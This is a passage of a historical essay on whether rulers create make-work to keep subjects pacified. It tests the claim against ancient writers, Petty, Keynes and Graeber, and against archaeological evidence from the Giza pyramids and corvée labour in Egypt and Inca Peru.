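# Make-work as a tool of rule, and whether governments after automation would use it

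## The claim, its history and how to test it

Make-work is work that someone pays for or compels mainly to keep people occupied, and whose output they would not buy for its own sake. An old claim is that rulers invent such work because people with nothing to do make trouble. Ancient writers made this claim about Egypt's pyramids, and later writers made it about armaments and office jobs. It now also appears in arguments about automation, where the concern is that if machines take over most paid work, governments might keep citizens busy with tasks nobody needs. Governments might also simply send people money. Current proposals include both a job guarantee (a standing public offer of a paid job) and a basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone).

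Writers who describe make-work as a tool of rule all mean that it pacifies people, making riot, rebellion or organised opposition less likely, but they differ on how. Some expect work to pacify people by wearing them out, some by filling their hours, and others by paying them or putting them under a foreman. Evidence for one of these mechanisms does not always support another.

### Aristotle and Pliny on the pyramids

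Aristotle's *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, says that tyrants hold on to power partly by keeping their subjects poor, so that the people, busy with their daily affairs, "may not have leisure to plot against their ruler". His examples are the pyramids, the offerings that the Cypselid family of Corinth made to the gods, the temple of Olympian Zeus that the Pisistratids began at Athens, and the works of Polycrates on Samos. All of these, he says, produced "constant occupation and poverty among the subject people". He also cites taxation at Syracuse, where the tyrant Dionysius took all of people's property in five years, and war, which a tyrant stirs up to keep his subjects busy and in need of a leader.

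The taxes show that Aristotle's argument is about people who already had work, not idle people who needed something to do. The tyrant took so much from them that their daily affairs filled all their time.

Pliny the Elder, the Roman encyclopedist, wrote about the pyramids in the 70s AD in his *Natural History* (36.75). He calls them a "superfluous and foolish display" of royal wealth, as translated in *Framing Egypt* (Leemreize 2016), a study of Roman writing about the country. He reports that, according to most authorities, the kings built them either to avoid leaving their money to successors and scheming rivals or to keep the common people from being unoccupied. Pliny uses the same Latin word, *otiosa*, for the superfluous display and the unoccupied people.

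Neither man was in a position to know. Aristotle wrote more than two thousand years after the great pyramids were built, and Pliny about 2,600 years after. Leemreize points out that Pliny worked from earlier books and did no fieldwork, and Pliny names Herodotus among his authorities on the pyramids. In the second book of his *Histories*, Herodotus repeats what Egyptians told him in the fifth century BC, that the two great pyramid-builders brought 106 years of misery and that people hated them too much to speak their names. In that story the next king let the people go back to their own business, which implies that they already had work to do. That fits Aristotle's version but is hard to reconcile with Pliny's.

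Both men were also making a case against kings. Aristotle wanted examples for his list of tyrants' tricks, which also includes planting spies and setting friends against each other. Pliny did not oppose one-man rule itself (he dedicated his encyclopedia to Titus, the next emperor), but he despised royal waste. Leemreize finds that Pliny ranked buildings largely by their usefulness and put Rome's sewers at the top. By that standard a pyramid was bound to seem pointless, whatever its builders intended. The two passages are good evidence of what educated Greeks and Romans believed about rulers, but almost worthless as evidence of why Egyptian kings built. For that we need the archaeology of Giza.

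Aristotle also describes an opposite way to preserve a tyranny, in which the ruler acts as a careful steward and wins consent. He says this ruler, too, should put up fine buildings, but in the manner of "a trustee and not a tyrant". A building project alone therefore does not show which method a tyrant is using.

### From Petty's pyramid to Graeber's offices

William Petty, a seventeenth-century English physician and economist, turned Aristotle's accusation into a proposal. In *A Treatise of Taxes and Contributions* (1662), he imagines a territory of 1,000 people. A hundred of them produce the food and clothing for everyone, 200 make goods for export, 400 work on ornament and pleasure, and 200 are governors, clergy, lawyers, doctors and traders. That leaves 100 people without work, though there is enough food for them. Petty does not want them to starve or be hanged, and he thinks begging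 and stealing would spoil them for work. So he proposes that the public feed them and set them to mending highways, building bridges and making rivers navigable.

Petty saw no harm in useless work, provided it used up no foreign goods. People could build "a useless Pyramid upon Salisbury Plain" or haul the stones of Stonehenge to Tower Hill in London. At worst, he argued, this would "keep their mindes to discipline and obedience" and their bodies fit for better work later.

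Few statements of the motive are plainer than that. But Petty was an adviser, not a ruler, and nobody built his pyramid. He argued first for roads, and obedience was his fallback argument. In a later book, *Political Arithmetick*, he was willing to drop the work requirement altogether. He argued that where the state has no work for beggars and thieves, the public does better to pay them a regular allowance out of taxes than to let them live off the credulous and lose able men to the gallows.

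In *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes discusses pyramids as a way to create employment, and obedience is no longer part of the argument. He suggests that the Treasury could fill old bottles with banknotes, bury them in disused coal mines, cover them with town rubbish and leave private firms to dig them up. Unemployment would disappear, because the diggers would spend their wages, the shopkeepers would spend what the diggers paid them, and so on. If people spend a fraction *c* of every extra pound, and none of it goes to taxes or imports, then a pound of new wages raises total income by 1 + *c* + *c*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *c*). With *c* at 0.8, the total is five pounds, whatever the first pound was spent on.

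Keynes joked that ancient Egypt was "doubly fortunate" because it had both pyramids to build and precious metals to look for. Two pyramids are twice as good as one, he observed, but two railways from London to York are not. He preferred useful work to waste, and said that building houses would be "more sensible" than burying bottles of banknotes for people to dig up. He meant the bottles for a country whose politicians would rather borrow for pure relief than for improvements that earned slightly less than the going rate of interest. Keynes wanted people to have jobs and incomes, and his argument did not depend on whether the work left them tired, watched or too busy to plot.

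George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) brought obedience back into the argument. It contains a forbidden treatise on how the ruling Party governs. In the treatise's account, machines could have ended drudgery for everyone, but people with comfort and leisure would learn to think, notice that their rulers served no purpose and get rid of them. So the Party keeps the factories running and holds living standards down by destroying the goods in endless war. The treatise rejects building pyramids, or digging holes and filling them in again, because these would use up labour without producing the fear and fervour that a hierarchy needs, above all among its own officials. The novel is satire, not evidence about any real government. Orwell added automation to Aristotle's argument. Aristotle had himself remarked elsewhere in *Politics* that masters would need no slaves if shuttles wove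 by themselves, but he never connected this to the temples that tyrants built.

The anthropologist David Graeber applied the claim to office work. His 2013 essay on "bullshit jobs", paid positions that the people who hold them think are pointless, gives a political explanation for the growing number of salaried administrative workers. It argues that the ruling class has worked out that a happy population with "free time on their hands is a mortal danger". The essay's evidence is the 1960s, a poor test of what idleness does because jobs were plentiful in most rich countries for much of that decade. Graeber (2018), in *Bullshit Jobs*, argues more carefully that nobody consciously designed the present regime of work, but that those in power may have left it alone because its effects suit them.

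In the book, Graeber also tells an origin story about a feudal lord with more food than his household needs. Runaways, orphans and criminals gather round the mansion. If the lord drives them off, they may become a dangerous class of vagabonds, so he puts them in uniform and gives them some minor or unnecessary task, which also makes him look good.

### Four ways that work could keep people quiet

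In Aristotle's account, the ruler exhausts people by taking their time, strength and property, so they have none to spare and cannot organise. This works on people who already have jobs, and it leaves them with a grievance. It works better the less they earn, so a payment from the state would undo it.

In Pliny's version, make-work controls people by occupying them, so it needs people whose days would otherwise be empty. It does not matter how good the pay is or whether the worker enjoys himself, because a man working on a scaffold at noon cannot be in the square. Paying him to stay at home would leave his day as empty as before.

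Under the income mechanism, the hours worked don't matter. Someone who can feed a family has less reason to riot and more to lose by it, so a cheque should prevent unrest as well as a wage of the same size. Keynes explains the economics, though he was concerned with unemployment, not revolt.

Supervision is a separate means of control. A worker is listed on a roll, reports to a foreman at a set place every morning, and loses his wage if he misbehaves. Petty's "discipline" and the lord's uniform both belong in this category. Aristotle also describes supervision, though he doesn't connect it to building. He says tyrants like their subjects to spend time at the palace gates, where they can hide very little and grow used to being humble.

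But he also says that tyrants ban clubs and common meals, because people who know one another come to trust one another and can then overthrow a tyrant. A great public work carries the same risk. Gathering several thousand discontented men on a building site under a foreman may make them easier to watch, but it may also help them get to know one another.

The mechanism matters most for a government with plenty of revenue and little need for anyone's labour. If income pacifies people, that government can send out payments without hiring foremen. It would have a reason to invent work if people are pacified by being kept busy or supervised. If exhaustion pacifies them, it would have a reason to keep them poor, whether or not they work.

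### What counts as make-work

Suppose a government wants a road between two towns and hires labourers to build it, some of whom had been unemployed. The road is an example of public works, the broadest of the terms, which covers any construction or services the state orders, whatever the motive and however useful the result. If the government picks the labourers because they are unemployed or poor, and offers the job in place of a handout, it is running work relief, which can still produce a good road.

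If the government pays labourers to build a road that ends in a bog, along a route no official would have paid for had everyone been in work, that is make-work. If it sends them the same money and lets them stay at home, that is a transfer, meaning money, food or goods given with no work required in return. If it orders every household to supply a man for twenty days, unpaid or nearly so, that is corvée, in effect a tax paid in labour, though the road they build may be the most useful one in the country.

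Whether a project is make-work depends on what the organiser would have bought if nobody had needed occupying, not on whether the workers were compelled or had been unemployed. Real cases tend to be mixed. A council might otherwise have built the same road ten years later with half the men and better machinery, in which case part of the wage bill paid for the road and part for keeping men occupied.

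The organiser's valuation counts here too, not a later critic's. Pliny saw no use in the pyramids, but a king who expected to spend eternity in one did. A tomb that its owner badly wants is not make-work, however little it benefits anyone else.

### The five-part test

The claim that a ruler used make-work to pacify people breaks into five questions, each with its own kind of evidence.

1. Were people idle? Farming calendars, unemployment counts and wage rates bear on this. If the state had to drag men from their fields, or if wages jumped when it began hiring, they were not.
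2. Did rulers fear them? The best evidence is what officials told each other in private, in cabinet minutes, police reports and letters to governors. Public speeches count for less, since a minister trying to get money out of a reluctant assembly has every reason to talk up the mob.
3. Did rulers create the work for that reason? Compare the dates and places of hiring with those of unrest, and look at who got the jobs. A government worried about rebellion will want young men from restless towns. One worried about hunger will also take on widows in quiet villages.
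4. Was the output secondary? Find out whether anyone finished the road, used it and repaired it, and whether engineers had drawn up plans before the unemployed appeared. Shovels in a place where machines were cheaper suggest that the jobs were the point.
5. Did unrest fall? A simple before-and-after comparison misleads, because governments tend to act when trouble is at its worst, and trouble at its worst often subsides anyway. Similar places that had no programme make a much better comparison.

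A case fully supports the claim only if the answer to all five questions is yes, but mixed answers are still useful. If a ruler feared idle men and invented work for them, but they rioted anyway, the case would confirm the motive but show that the work didn't prevent unrest. Private papers almost never survive from ancient cases, so the questions about fear and motive often can't be answered.

Aristotle's own figures allow a rough test of whether such projects prevented unrest. In his list of the longest-lived Greek tyrannies, two of the families whose projects he had compared to the pyramids rank second and third. The Cypselids ruled Corinth for 73 and a half years, and the Pisistratids held power for 35 years, interrupted by two exiles. Their long rule fits the claim, but Aristotle does not credit the offerings or the temple for it. He explains the Cypselids' survival by saying that Cypselus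 was a popular leader who went without a bodyguard and that his son Periander was a good soldier. The longest tyranny, which lasted a century at Sicyon, he attributes chiefly to its rulers' moderate treatment of their subjects. Three dynasties are too few to prove much either way.

### Rival explanations

Rulers have other reasons to put large numbers of people to work, and each should leave traces that differ from those of pacification.

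| Explanation | What the ruler wants | What would favour it over pacification |
|---|---|---|
| Taxation in labour | Work from people who have little money to tax | Fixed quotas per household or district, the same in calm years as in troubled ones |
| Display of power | Prestige before subjects and rivals | Costly materials and prominent sites, with skilled craftsmen preferred to crowds |
| Religion | A tomb, temple or rite that the ruler believes in | Similar spending on rituals and offerings that employ few people |
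| Patronage | Political support in exchange for jobs, which the giver can take back | Jobs for loyal followers, with hiring that peaks before elections or successions |
| Relief of hardship | Fewer hungry people | Jobs for the poorest, including those who threaten nobody |
| Economic stimulus | More spending and employment | Budgets that track unemployment and ignore riots |

Several of these can be true of one project. In a single sentence, Pliny cited display, a king's wish to spend his money before his heirs could get it, and the idleness of commoners. Petty wanted surplus workers to be fed, disciplined and useful to trade.

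Two of the rival explanations, patronage and relief, are hard to separate from pacification even with good records. Patronage overlaps with it when a ruler gives opponents jobs to buy them off, and relief does when officials feed the hungry to prevent riots. To separate relief from pacification, researchers can look at how the government treated poor people who posed no threat. If it helped them as readily as it helped the young men near the capital, hardship explains the programme well enough without fear of unrest.

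### Why a pacifying effect does not prove a pacifying motive

A fall in unrest after a state gives people work doesn't show that the state meant to reduce unrest, though this is the usual argument for the claim. Nearly every explanation in the table could lead to less unrest, because fed people riot less whether the minister who fed them acted out of fear or kindness.

Calm after a programme is weak evidence that the government meant to pacify people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that calm follows 60 out of every 100 programmes that governments set up to pacify, and 50 out of every 100 that they set up purely to relieve hunger. If the two motives seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing calm would raise the odds of pacification only to six to five. A private memorandum in which a minister worries about the mob and asks for a road to keep it busy is much stronger evidence, because someone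 who cared only about hunger would be unlikely to write it. Similarly, a programme that ended in riots may still have been intended solely to pacify.

Graeber distinguishes the reasons a person takes a pointless job, the economic forces that multiply such jobs, and the reasons nobody in power intervenes. Those in power can have a motive for not intervening even when nobody planned the outcome. For example, a scheme might begin purely as relief and survive because officials noticed how calm the towns had become. The test therefore has to cover motives both for starting a programme and for keeping it. Evidence about why a programme was kept tends to appear when someone proposes abolishing it and others have to explain their objections.

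Graeber offers one such moment as a possible "smoking gun". Barack Obama, explaining his doubts about a single public health insurer for the United States, said that the paperwork it would save represented one, two or three million jobs at private insurance companies, and asked, "Where are we employing them?" Obama said this in 2006, when he was a senator, though Graeber presents it as a sitting president's account of his own health law. The remark does support Graeber in showing a leading politician counting the loss of unneeded jobs as a reason against reform. But Obama was worried about where these people would find other work. That is concern about hardship, or perhaps about votes, and nothing he said suggests that he expected them to riot.

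## The pyramids of Egypt

Egypt's kings built seven great pyramids in little more than a century, starting with Zoser's Step Pyramid at Saqqara and ending with Menkaure's at Giza, around 2500 BC. Kurt Mendelssohn, an Oxford physicist, made the strongest modern argument that the kings cared more about the work than about the tomb, though he proposed a different motive from the one Aristotle and Pliny gave.

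### Mendelssohn's theory

Mendelssohn (1971), in *A Scientist Looks at the Pyramids*, based his argument on the ruined pyramid at Meidum, south of Saqqara. It is now a stone tower more than 40 metres high, surrounded by huge mounds of rubble. Its builders had twice completed it as a step pyramid before they decided to add an outer layer of stone to give it smooth sides, rising at about 52 degrees. Mendelssohn estimated that most of the missing stone was still in the mounds, and concluded that the outer layer had slid off during construction. Egyptologists had thought that later generations carted it away for building material. The layer was about seven metres thick at the height of the second step, no wall supported it, and the polished faces of the old step pyramid were too smooth to hold it in place.

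The sides of the next pyramid, at Dashur, start at 52 degrees and flatten to about 43.5 degrees a third of the way up to the planned summit. Mendelssohn thought the builders changed the angle because they had heard what happened at Meidum and were afraid. He rejected the usual explanation, that the king had died and they wanted to finish quickly, because the change saved less than a tenth of the stone. His figure is right. The top two-thirds of a pyramid's height contains (2/3)³, or 30%, of its volume, and the flatter angle removes about a quarter of that, or 8% of the whole. The other 70% lies in the bottom third. So if he was right about why the angle changed, the builders at Dashur had done most of their work before the builders at Meidum finished theirs.

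The wide lower layers of a pyramid can absorb every available worker, but there is room for only a few near the top. Mendelssohn argued that if the state built one pyramid at a time, after twenty years or so it would have had to send home a vast workforce that had come to rely on it for food. He believed that no economy could have stood this, and concluded from the overlap that officials started each new pyramid as men came free from the last, "whether or not there was a pharaoh ready to be buried". That would explain why Egyptologists had three huge pyramids to assign to one king, Sneferu.

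He thought the kings came to do this deliberately. Egypt had been a loose collection of villages with their own gods, and a huge shared project gave it central administration, a national food supply and a disciplined workforce. In his words, the Egyptians "invented the state". He also thought the workers came willingly. The overseers' weapons were not much better than the workers' own, so forcing 100,000 men to build would have taken a large army every year for a century.

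Mendelssohn's theory is about make-work in one sense, since the organisers wanted the labour more than the tomb, but it is not about pacification. He never suggests that the kings feared their subjects. In his account, the kings brought together men from villages with old enmities to work side by side, whereas Aristotle's tyrants tried to stop their subjects from getting to know one another.

Parts of the theory now look doubtful. More than a thousand years after Sneferu, Egyptian visitors left admiring graffiti in the small temple at the foot of the Meidum pyramid. They could hardly have done so if an avalanche of stone had buried the temple during construction, so much of the collapse probably came later. Egyptologists now generally credit Sneferu with building all three pyramids, and their construction would also have overlapped if he kept building until he had a tomb he trusted.

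The argument about dismissing the workers is weak even on Mendelssohn's own assumptions. He believed that most of them came for three months a year, while the Nile covered their fields. Men who farmed for the other nine months did not depend entirely on the state, and once a pyramid was complete they could have spent the flood at home, as their grandfathers had. He also thought that the state wound down the building of great pyramids fairly quickly and moved the workers to more profitable tasks. If officials could do that after the last great pyramid, they could presumably have done it after the first.

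### Herodotus's 100,000 and the modern 20,000

The figure of 100,000 workers comes from Herodotus. Egyptians told him that this many men had spent twenty years on the Great Pyramid, the tomb of Sneferu's son Khufu. He mentions three-month shifts, which could mean either that a fresh 100,000 arrived every three months or that 100,000 worked for three months each year. Mendelssohn adopted the second reading, which was then the usual one, and matched the three months to the annual flood.

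Modern estimates are much lower. The Egyptologist Dan Potter, writing in History Today, gives a total of 20,000 workers for the pyramid site, quarries and transport teams. Harvard Magazine's *Who Built the Pyramids?*, a profile of the archaeologist Mark Lehner, mentions recent estimates of a few thousand.

Researchers reach such figures by working backwards from the amount of stone. The Great Pyramid contains about 2.3 million blocks, according to Symonds in *Records of the pyramid builders*, an article based on interviews with Lehner and the Egyptologist Pierre Tallet. If the job took 26 years, crews had to set about 88,000 blocks a year, or 240 a day with no days off. If each block took 20 man-days to cut, haul and set, a figure used here only for illustration, the work would occupy 4,800 men. Ramp-builders, boatmen, coppersmiths, bakers and brewers could bring the total to 10,000 or 20,000.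 The total depends heavily on which workers researchers count and how many years they allow for construction.

The estimated size of the workforce also depends on how much of the year crews worked. If they had built only during a three-month flood season, they would have had to set nearly 1,000 blocks a day and would have needed about four times as many men. A workforce of 100,000 working for a quarter of the year does as much as 25,000 working all year, so Herodotus's number is closer to the modern one than it looks if his informants were counting everybody who served in a year and modern researchers are counting those at work on a given day.

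No census survives, but the geographer Karl Butzer estimated in 1976 that Egypt had about 1.6 million people in 2500 BC, based on the area of farmland and a guess at how densely people lived on it. A workforce of 20,000 would then be 1.25% of the population. If a quarter of the population, or 400,000 people, were men of working age, and nearly all of the workers were men, the workforce would be about 5% of those men. That share rises to 8% if the population was one million and falls to 4% if it was two million. Herodotus's 100,000 workers, all working at once, would have been a quarter of the 400,000 men.

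On the modern estimate, about one working man in 20 was at Giza at any given time. If all 20,000 had been replaced every three months, 80,000 men could have served in a year, but each would have been free for the other nine months. Anyone who thinks the flood left several hundred thousand farmers dangerously idle has to explain why the king employed so few of them. He might have feared only a few thousand men near the capital, and work at Giza could have occupied them. In that case, the workforce should have consisted of local troublemakers, but the archaeology points to a different sort of person.

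### The town and the cemetery at Giza

In 1988 Lehner's team, Ancient Egypt Research Associates (AERA), began excavating Heit el-Ghurab, a town 400 metres south of the Sphinx. According to AERA's *The Lost City of the Pyramids*, the crown built the town as a base for the pyramid works of Khafre and Menkaure, and probably those of Khufu before them. It covered more than seven hectares and had bakeries, workshops, royal grain silos and houses for administrators. Boats brought supplies during the flood, and men and animals hauled them in at other times, so the town stayed open when the water fell. The authorities demolished the town once Menkaure's pyramid was complete. *Neighborhood to National Network* (Lehner 2019) describes twenty hectares of settlement at the foot of the plateau, which central authorities laid out to house and supply the builders.

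Part of the town consists of 40 long galleries in four blocks. In 2002, members of the team lay down in one and found that it could sleep 40 to 50 people, Symonds reports. At that density the galleries could hold 1,600 to 2,000 people, at most a tenth of the estimated workforce, although sleeping lofts would have made room for more. Lehner first thought the galleries were barracks for labourers who came in rotation, and that the permanent staff lived in a more haphazard quarter next door. He later noticed that much of the pottery and wood in the labourers' part of town came from the Levant, and now believes the place was also a wealthy river port, according to the magazine Archaeology. He has also suggested that royal guards may have used the galleries. No one yet knows where most of the ordinary labourers slept.

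The town's residents ate well. The bone specialist Richard Redding found enough cattle, sheep and goat to feed several thousand people meat every day, and many of the cattle were young males, the best beef. History News Network's *Feeding Egypt's 10,000 pyramid builders* describes a massive catering operation for the men who built Menkaure's pyramid. This evidence counts against the idea that the builders were slaves, and against Aristotle's picture of a ruler who uses building to keep his people poor. But it doesn't show that the men who dragged the blocks got the beef, since officials and craftsmen lived in the town too. Harvard Magazine presumes that the meat went to skilled workers.

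Lehner suggested to Harvard Magazine that comparing the pyramids to the Works Progress Administration, an American jobs programme of the 1930s, may be a mistake. The Giza bakers used much the same method as any household and repeated it in bakery after bakery. He suspects that the state also built the pyramids by multiplying household-sized units. It had not yet learned to run large unified projects, and an employment policy was even further beyond it.

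In 1990 a tourist's horse stumbled on a mud-brick wall close to the town, and Egyptian archaeologists led by Zahi Hawass began to uncover a cemetery. The lower part holds about 600 small tombs and 60 larger ones, which probably belonged to overseers. The slope above holds more than 40 finer tombs of craftsmen and officials, including that of an overseer of carpenters. Some of the humbler builders reinforced their tombs with chips of granite and limestone left over from royal construction. According to Harvard Magazine, Hawass sees evidence in the skeletons that pyramid-building was dangerous.

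A king would be unlikely to let slaves build themselves tombs so near his own. But the cemetery at Giza is a biased sample of the workforce. It mostly holds permanent staff and labourers who died on the job, because labourers who survived their term of service went home, and their families buried them in their villages.

Gangs painted their names on the stones, including "Friends of Khufu" and "Drunkards of Menkaure". Mendelssohn took similar names as a sign of willing workers and friendly rivalry. He compared this to the big construction projects he had asked about in China, where he learned that there were always enough volunteers. The comparison is poor, since Chinese villagers in the 1960s could not easily refuse. The names are also weak evidence that the workers were willing, because conscripts give their units cheerful nicknames too.

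### Merer's year

The best evidence of who worked and when comes from Wadi al-Jarf, a harbour on the Red Sea. In 2013 Tallet's team found hundreds of papyrus fragments there, left by a group of boatmen near the end of Khufu's reign. They are the oldest papyrus documents yet found in Egypt, and they include food accounts and the daily logs of an inspector named Merer. Tallet published the two best-preserved logs in *Les papyrus de la mer Rouge I* (2017).

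The entries are terse. Merer's men spend a day hauling stones at the Tura quarries, across the Nile from Giza. They load a boat, sail to an artificial lake near the pyramid, sleep beside it and deliver the stone the next day. An official called Idjeru goes to Heliopolis for food and returns three days later with 40 sacks of bread. On one July day, possibly 15 crews work on a dyke near the lake, which would be 600 men if each crew was the size of Merer's. Merer doesn't explain how workers lifted the blocks or why the king wanted a pyramid.

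A scribe named Dedi kept a second set of logs for the whole team. Tallet's *An Overview* (2021) reconstructs most of a year from the two sets. The months are approximate, and the table adds what Egyptian farmers would have been doing at the time.

| Month | The team's work | The farming year |
|---|---|---|
| June | Duties at royal institutions in Giza, such as storehouses | Slack season after the harvest |
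| July | Carrying labourers to Giza by boat, then repairing a dyke and opening it to fill the basins | Nile rising |
| August | Canal work or the first stone shipments (the records are unclear) | Flood at its peak |
| September to November | Limestone from Tura, about three round trips every ten days | Water falling, then sowing |
| December | Building what was probably a jetty on the Delta coast | Crops growing |
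| January to March | No surviving records | Crops growing, early harvest |
| April onwards | Red Sea crossing and work in Sinai | Harvest, then slack season |

The team therefore worked in about nine months of the year. The men may have been on leave for the other three, or damp may have destroyed the logs from those months. They worked at Giza for roughly six months, from before the flood until farmers were sowing, and were probably on the Red Sea during the harvest. Farmers working only in their off-season could not have kept that schedule. Tallet told Symonds that the men were specialists who spent most of the year on projects related to the pyramid.

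That is solid evidence about one team of boatmen, but the hauling gangs may have been different. Heavy boats could reach Giza only while the Nile was high, so river transport was itself seasonal. The labourers Merer's boats carried to Giza in July, just before the fields flooded, may well have been farmers arriving for a seasonal shift. Most likely, a permanent core worked most of the year and a larger body of conscripts came and went.

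Published figures for the size of Merer's team range from 160 to 1,000. *An Overview* divides it into four crews, or phyles, of about 40 men each, for a total of about 160, an estimate based mainly on their rations. *The Harbor of Khufu on the Red Sea Coast at Wadi al-Jarf* (Tallet and Marouard, 2014), an early report on the site, put Merer in charge of "about 200 men", in a passage that Facts and Details reproduces. Before the papyri were found, Egyptologists had worked out from gang marks at Giza that a gang of 1,000 had five phyles of 200, and the early report probably took its number from that model. History Today combines the old and new figures, giving a team of about 1,000 with four crews of about 40, which do not add up. The figure of 160 is the best supported because it is based on this team's own food accounts, and crews of about 40 also fit the galleries, which slept 40 to 50.

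The men's scribes called them by a term that also meant the king's court and that Tallet translates as "the Elite". They received cloth as well as food, and probably worked close to the royal palace. If their treatment had a political purpose, it looks more like patronage than an effort to keep idle men from causing unrest.

### Duty, devotion and flight

The builders were probably not slaves, but they were not necessarily volunteers. Lehner told Harvard Magazine that almost everyone in Egypt owed labour to someone higher up. The Egyptians called this obligation *bak*. It was a form of corvée, and even the highest officials owed it. Lehner compares it to an Amish barn-raising, which is a religious event and a feast, but which a young man may have no choice about attending.

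Hawass puts more weight on faith, holding that Egyptians built the pyramids out of love and religious conviction and that nobody forced them. But he also describes labourers going home after completing their civic duty. The two accounts are partly compatible, since people can believe in a duty that the state would punish them for neglecting. Still, there is little evidence that the labourers worked out of love. The tombs at Giza show that some builders had status and shared the king's hopes for an afterlife, but not how a farmer from the Delta felt about being summoned.

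Other evidence suggests that many people wanted to avoid the duty. In the 25th century BC, within about a century of the Great Pyramid, King Neferirkare issued a decree for the temple at Abydos that forbade officials to take its priests and field workers for labour in the district. An official who disobeyed was to lose his property and do forced labour himself. About 150 years later, Pepi I exempted the settlements attached to Sneferu's pyramids at Dashur from work for the palace. Kings would have had little reason to threaten their own officials unless the officials had been taking other people's workers. The exemptions protected temples and cults more than labourers, who still had to work the temple's land. But they show that labour was scarce enough for royal institutions to compete for it, which makes it unlikely that the king had too many idle subjects.

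The clearest evidence that workers ran away comes from a later papyrus, now in the Brooklyn Museum. Dating from around 1800 BC, it contains a prison register of nearly 80 people who had fled labour owed to the state. Officials seem to have held fugitives' relatives until the fugitives turned up, since many entries record an order to release a man's people. The register is some seven centuries younger than the Great Pyramid and concerns a differently organised state, so it cannot show how many men ran away from Giza. But it does answer Mendelssohn's point about the missing army, because a government that keeps a list of names and can detain people's relatives can compel labour without many soldiers.

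Wealthy Egyptians feared that they would be called up for labor even after death. From about the same period, they placed small figures called shabtis in their tombs, with a spell telling the figure to answer "Here I am" when the gods summoned the dead person to work in the fields.

### What the kings wanted

No king or official of the pyramid age left an explanation of why the state built on this scale, so historians have to infer its motive from how it used the labour.

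The pyramids' use as tombs explains much about them. Around each pyramid stood temples where priests maintained the dead king's cult, and the papyri probably mention a place for embalming at Khufu's. Builders aligned the pyramids closely with the points of the compass and aimed the entrance passages at the part of the sky around which the stars turn. Keeping labourers occupied did not require that precision. According to Mendelssohn himself, Egyptians may have believed that the king's ascent to the sun mattered to everyone's afterlife. If so, the finished pyramid mattered greatly to the workers as well as to the king.

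The finish of Khufu's pyramid and temples was meant for display. His builders brought fine white limestone across the river for the pyramid's outer faces, laid black basalt in the temples and sent expeditions to Sinai for copper to make tools. These choices required skill and transport, whereas a ruler who only wanted to keep men busy could have had them pile up local rubble.

The evidence that building pyramids helped form the Egyptian state is stronger than the evidence that kings built them for that purpose. Symonds writes that the need for pyramids created the need for a state, and Lehner likes to ask "how the pyramids built Egypt". Merer's paperwork makes that easy to believe, but it doesn't show that Sneferu planned it. Mendelssohn's best evidence for a plan is that builders after Zoser gave up elaborate surrounding walls and put their effort into bulk, which took more workers and less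 skill. But a king who wanted people to see his tomb from a day's journey away would also have chosen bulk. The pyramid-builders also didn't start from nothing, since Egypt had already had kings for several centuries, and Tallet has found Egyptian inscriptions in Sinai from about 3200 BC.

The state also had many other uses for labour. In a single year, the same team moved stone, maintained canals, built in the Delta and sailed to Sinai. *An Overview* connects the Delta job to a long royal effort to settle and farm the region, in which officials ran estates and planted vines and date palms. Any man at Giza could have been digging a canal instead, whereas Petty's imaginary territory had a hundred spare workers.

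The Old Kingdom lasted for roughly three centuries after its kings stopped building giant pyramids. Menkaure's pyramid has only about a tenth of the volume of Khafre's, and later kings also built smaller and shoddier ones. If work on the giant pyramids had been keeping a restless population under control, cutting it back so sharply should have been dangerous. The evidence is not conclusive, because records of riots might not have survived and kings may have found the workers something else to do, but nothing suggests that order depended on the pyramids.

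Egyptian sources do not say that the pyramids were built to keep people busy, but their silence rules out very little. A king who feared his people would not have carved that on his tomb, and a boatman's log is unlikely to mention it. Later Egyptians did write about unrest, however. The *Teaching for King Merikare*, a book of royal advice composed some centuries after Giza, tells the king to kill a popular agitator and erase his name. It also urges him to build monuments for the gods because they keep the builder's name alive, but it does not suggest building as a way to prevent rebellion. Khufu may still have wanted to keep commoners from being idle, but so far that motive appears only in Pliny and the writers who followed him. The Egyptian evidence fits a king who wanted a tomb and had the right to call up men to build it.

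## Forced labour for the state in Peru, China and colonial Africa

Corvée, the labour Egyptians owed their king, suits governments whose subjects have little money. Such a government can demand grain or cloth instead, but goods are hard to move far. A porter who carries 30 kilograms of maize and eats one kilogram a day can't deliver any of it to a place 15 days away, because he eats half on the way there and needs the other half to get home. If he leaves the maize behind and walks to a building site with a full storehouse, he can work there all season.

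Calling farmers up in the slack season further reduces what their families lose, and the state still gets the same road. A day of farm work is worth much more at harvest than a month later, and farmers cannot save spare days for busy times. A slack-season levy therefore doesn't show that officials worried about idle men, because officials who cared only about roads would choose the same months.

### The Inca mit'a

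The Inca Empire ruled much of the Andes from around 1400 until the Spanish invasion of the 1530s. It had ten million or more subjects and no coins, and it relied heavily on the mit'a, a system in which people took turns working for the state. *Economies of the Inca World* (Covey and Dalton, 2025) describes how officials in some highland provinces grouped households into units of ten, a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand. The officials recorded the figures on knotted cords called quipus, and local lords had to find the workers.

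Morris and von Hagen (2012) write in *Laborers, Servants, and "Chosen Women" in the Inca Empire* that the duty fell on able-bodied heads of household, who served seasonally and kept their ties to home even when they travelled far. The same rotation supplied soldiers. Garcilaso de la Vega, the son of a conquistador and an Inca princess, writes in an extract on World History Commons that only the man owed the work, but his family could help him finish it, so people considered a man with many children rich. Officials could not force his wife and children to help, "as long as they were not idle".

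The length of a turn is uncertain. Families herded animals, wove their own clothes and made their own tools as well as farming, so it is hard to believe the popular claim that a family needed 65 days a year for its own fields and gave the state the rest.

In principle the state fed and equipped anyone working away from home. It could do this because the mit'a also produced the food, as some people worked the Inca's own fields and the harvest went into storehouses that supplied other workers. Practice varied, though. Pedro de Cieza de León, a Spanish soldier who questioned Inca nobles in Cuzco around 1550, wrote that the provinces sent 20,000 men to build the great fortress above the city, and that their villages had to send provisions. Of these men, 4,000 quarried stone, 6,000 hauled it on cables and the rest dug foundations and cut timber. They worked until others relieved them. Cieza also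 says that when a province sent men to the mines, its neighbours had to sow and harvest the miners' fields.

The state got roads, terraces, canals and armies in return. Covey and Dalton point out that a ruler could press his subjects harder for a season or two and store enough food for a large campaign. He repaid them with meals, maize beer and feasts, which Covey and Dalton call a fiction of royal reciprocity. Archaeologists digging in the villages around Cuzco have found some of the decorated pottery used at state festivities, but very little gold or silver.

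### Huayna Capac and the hill

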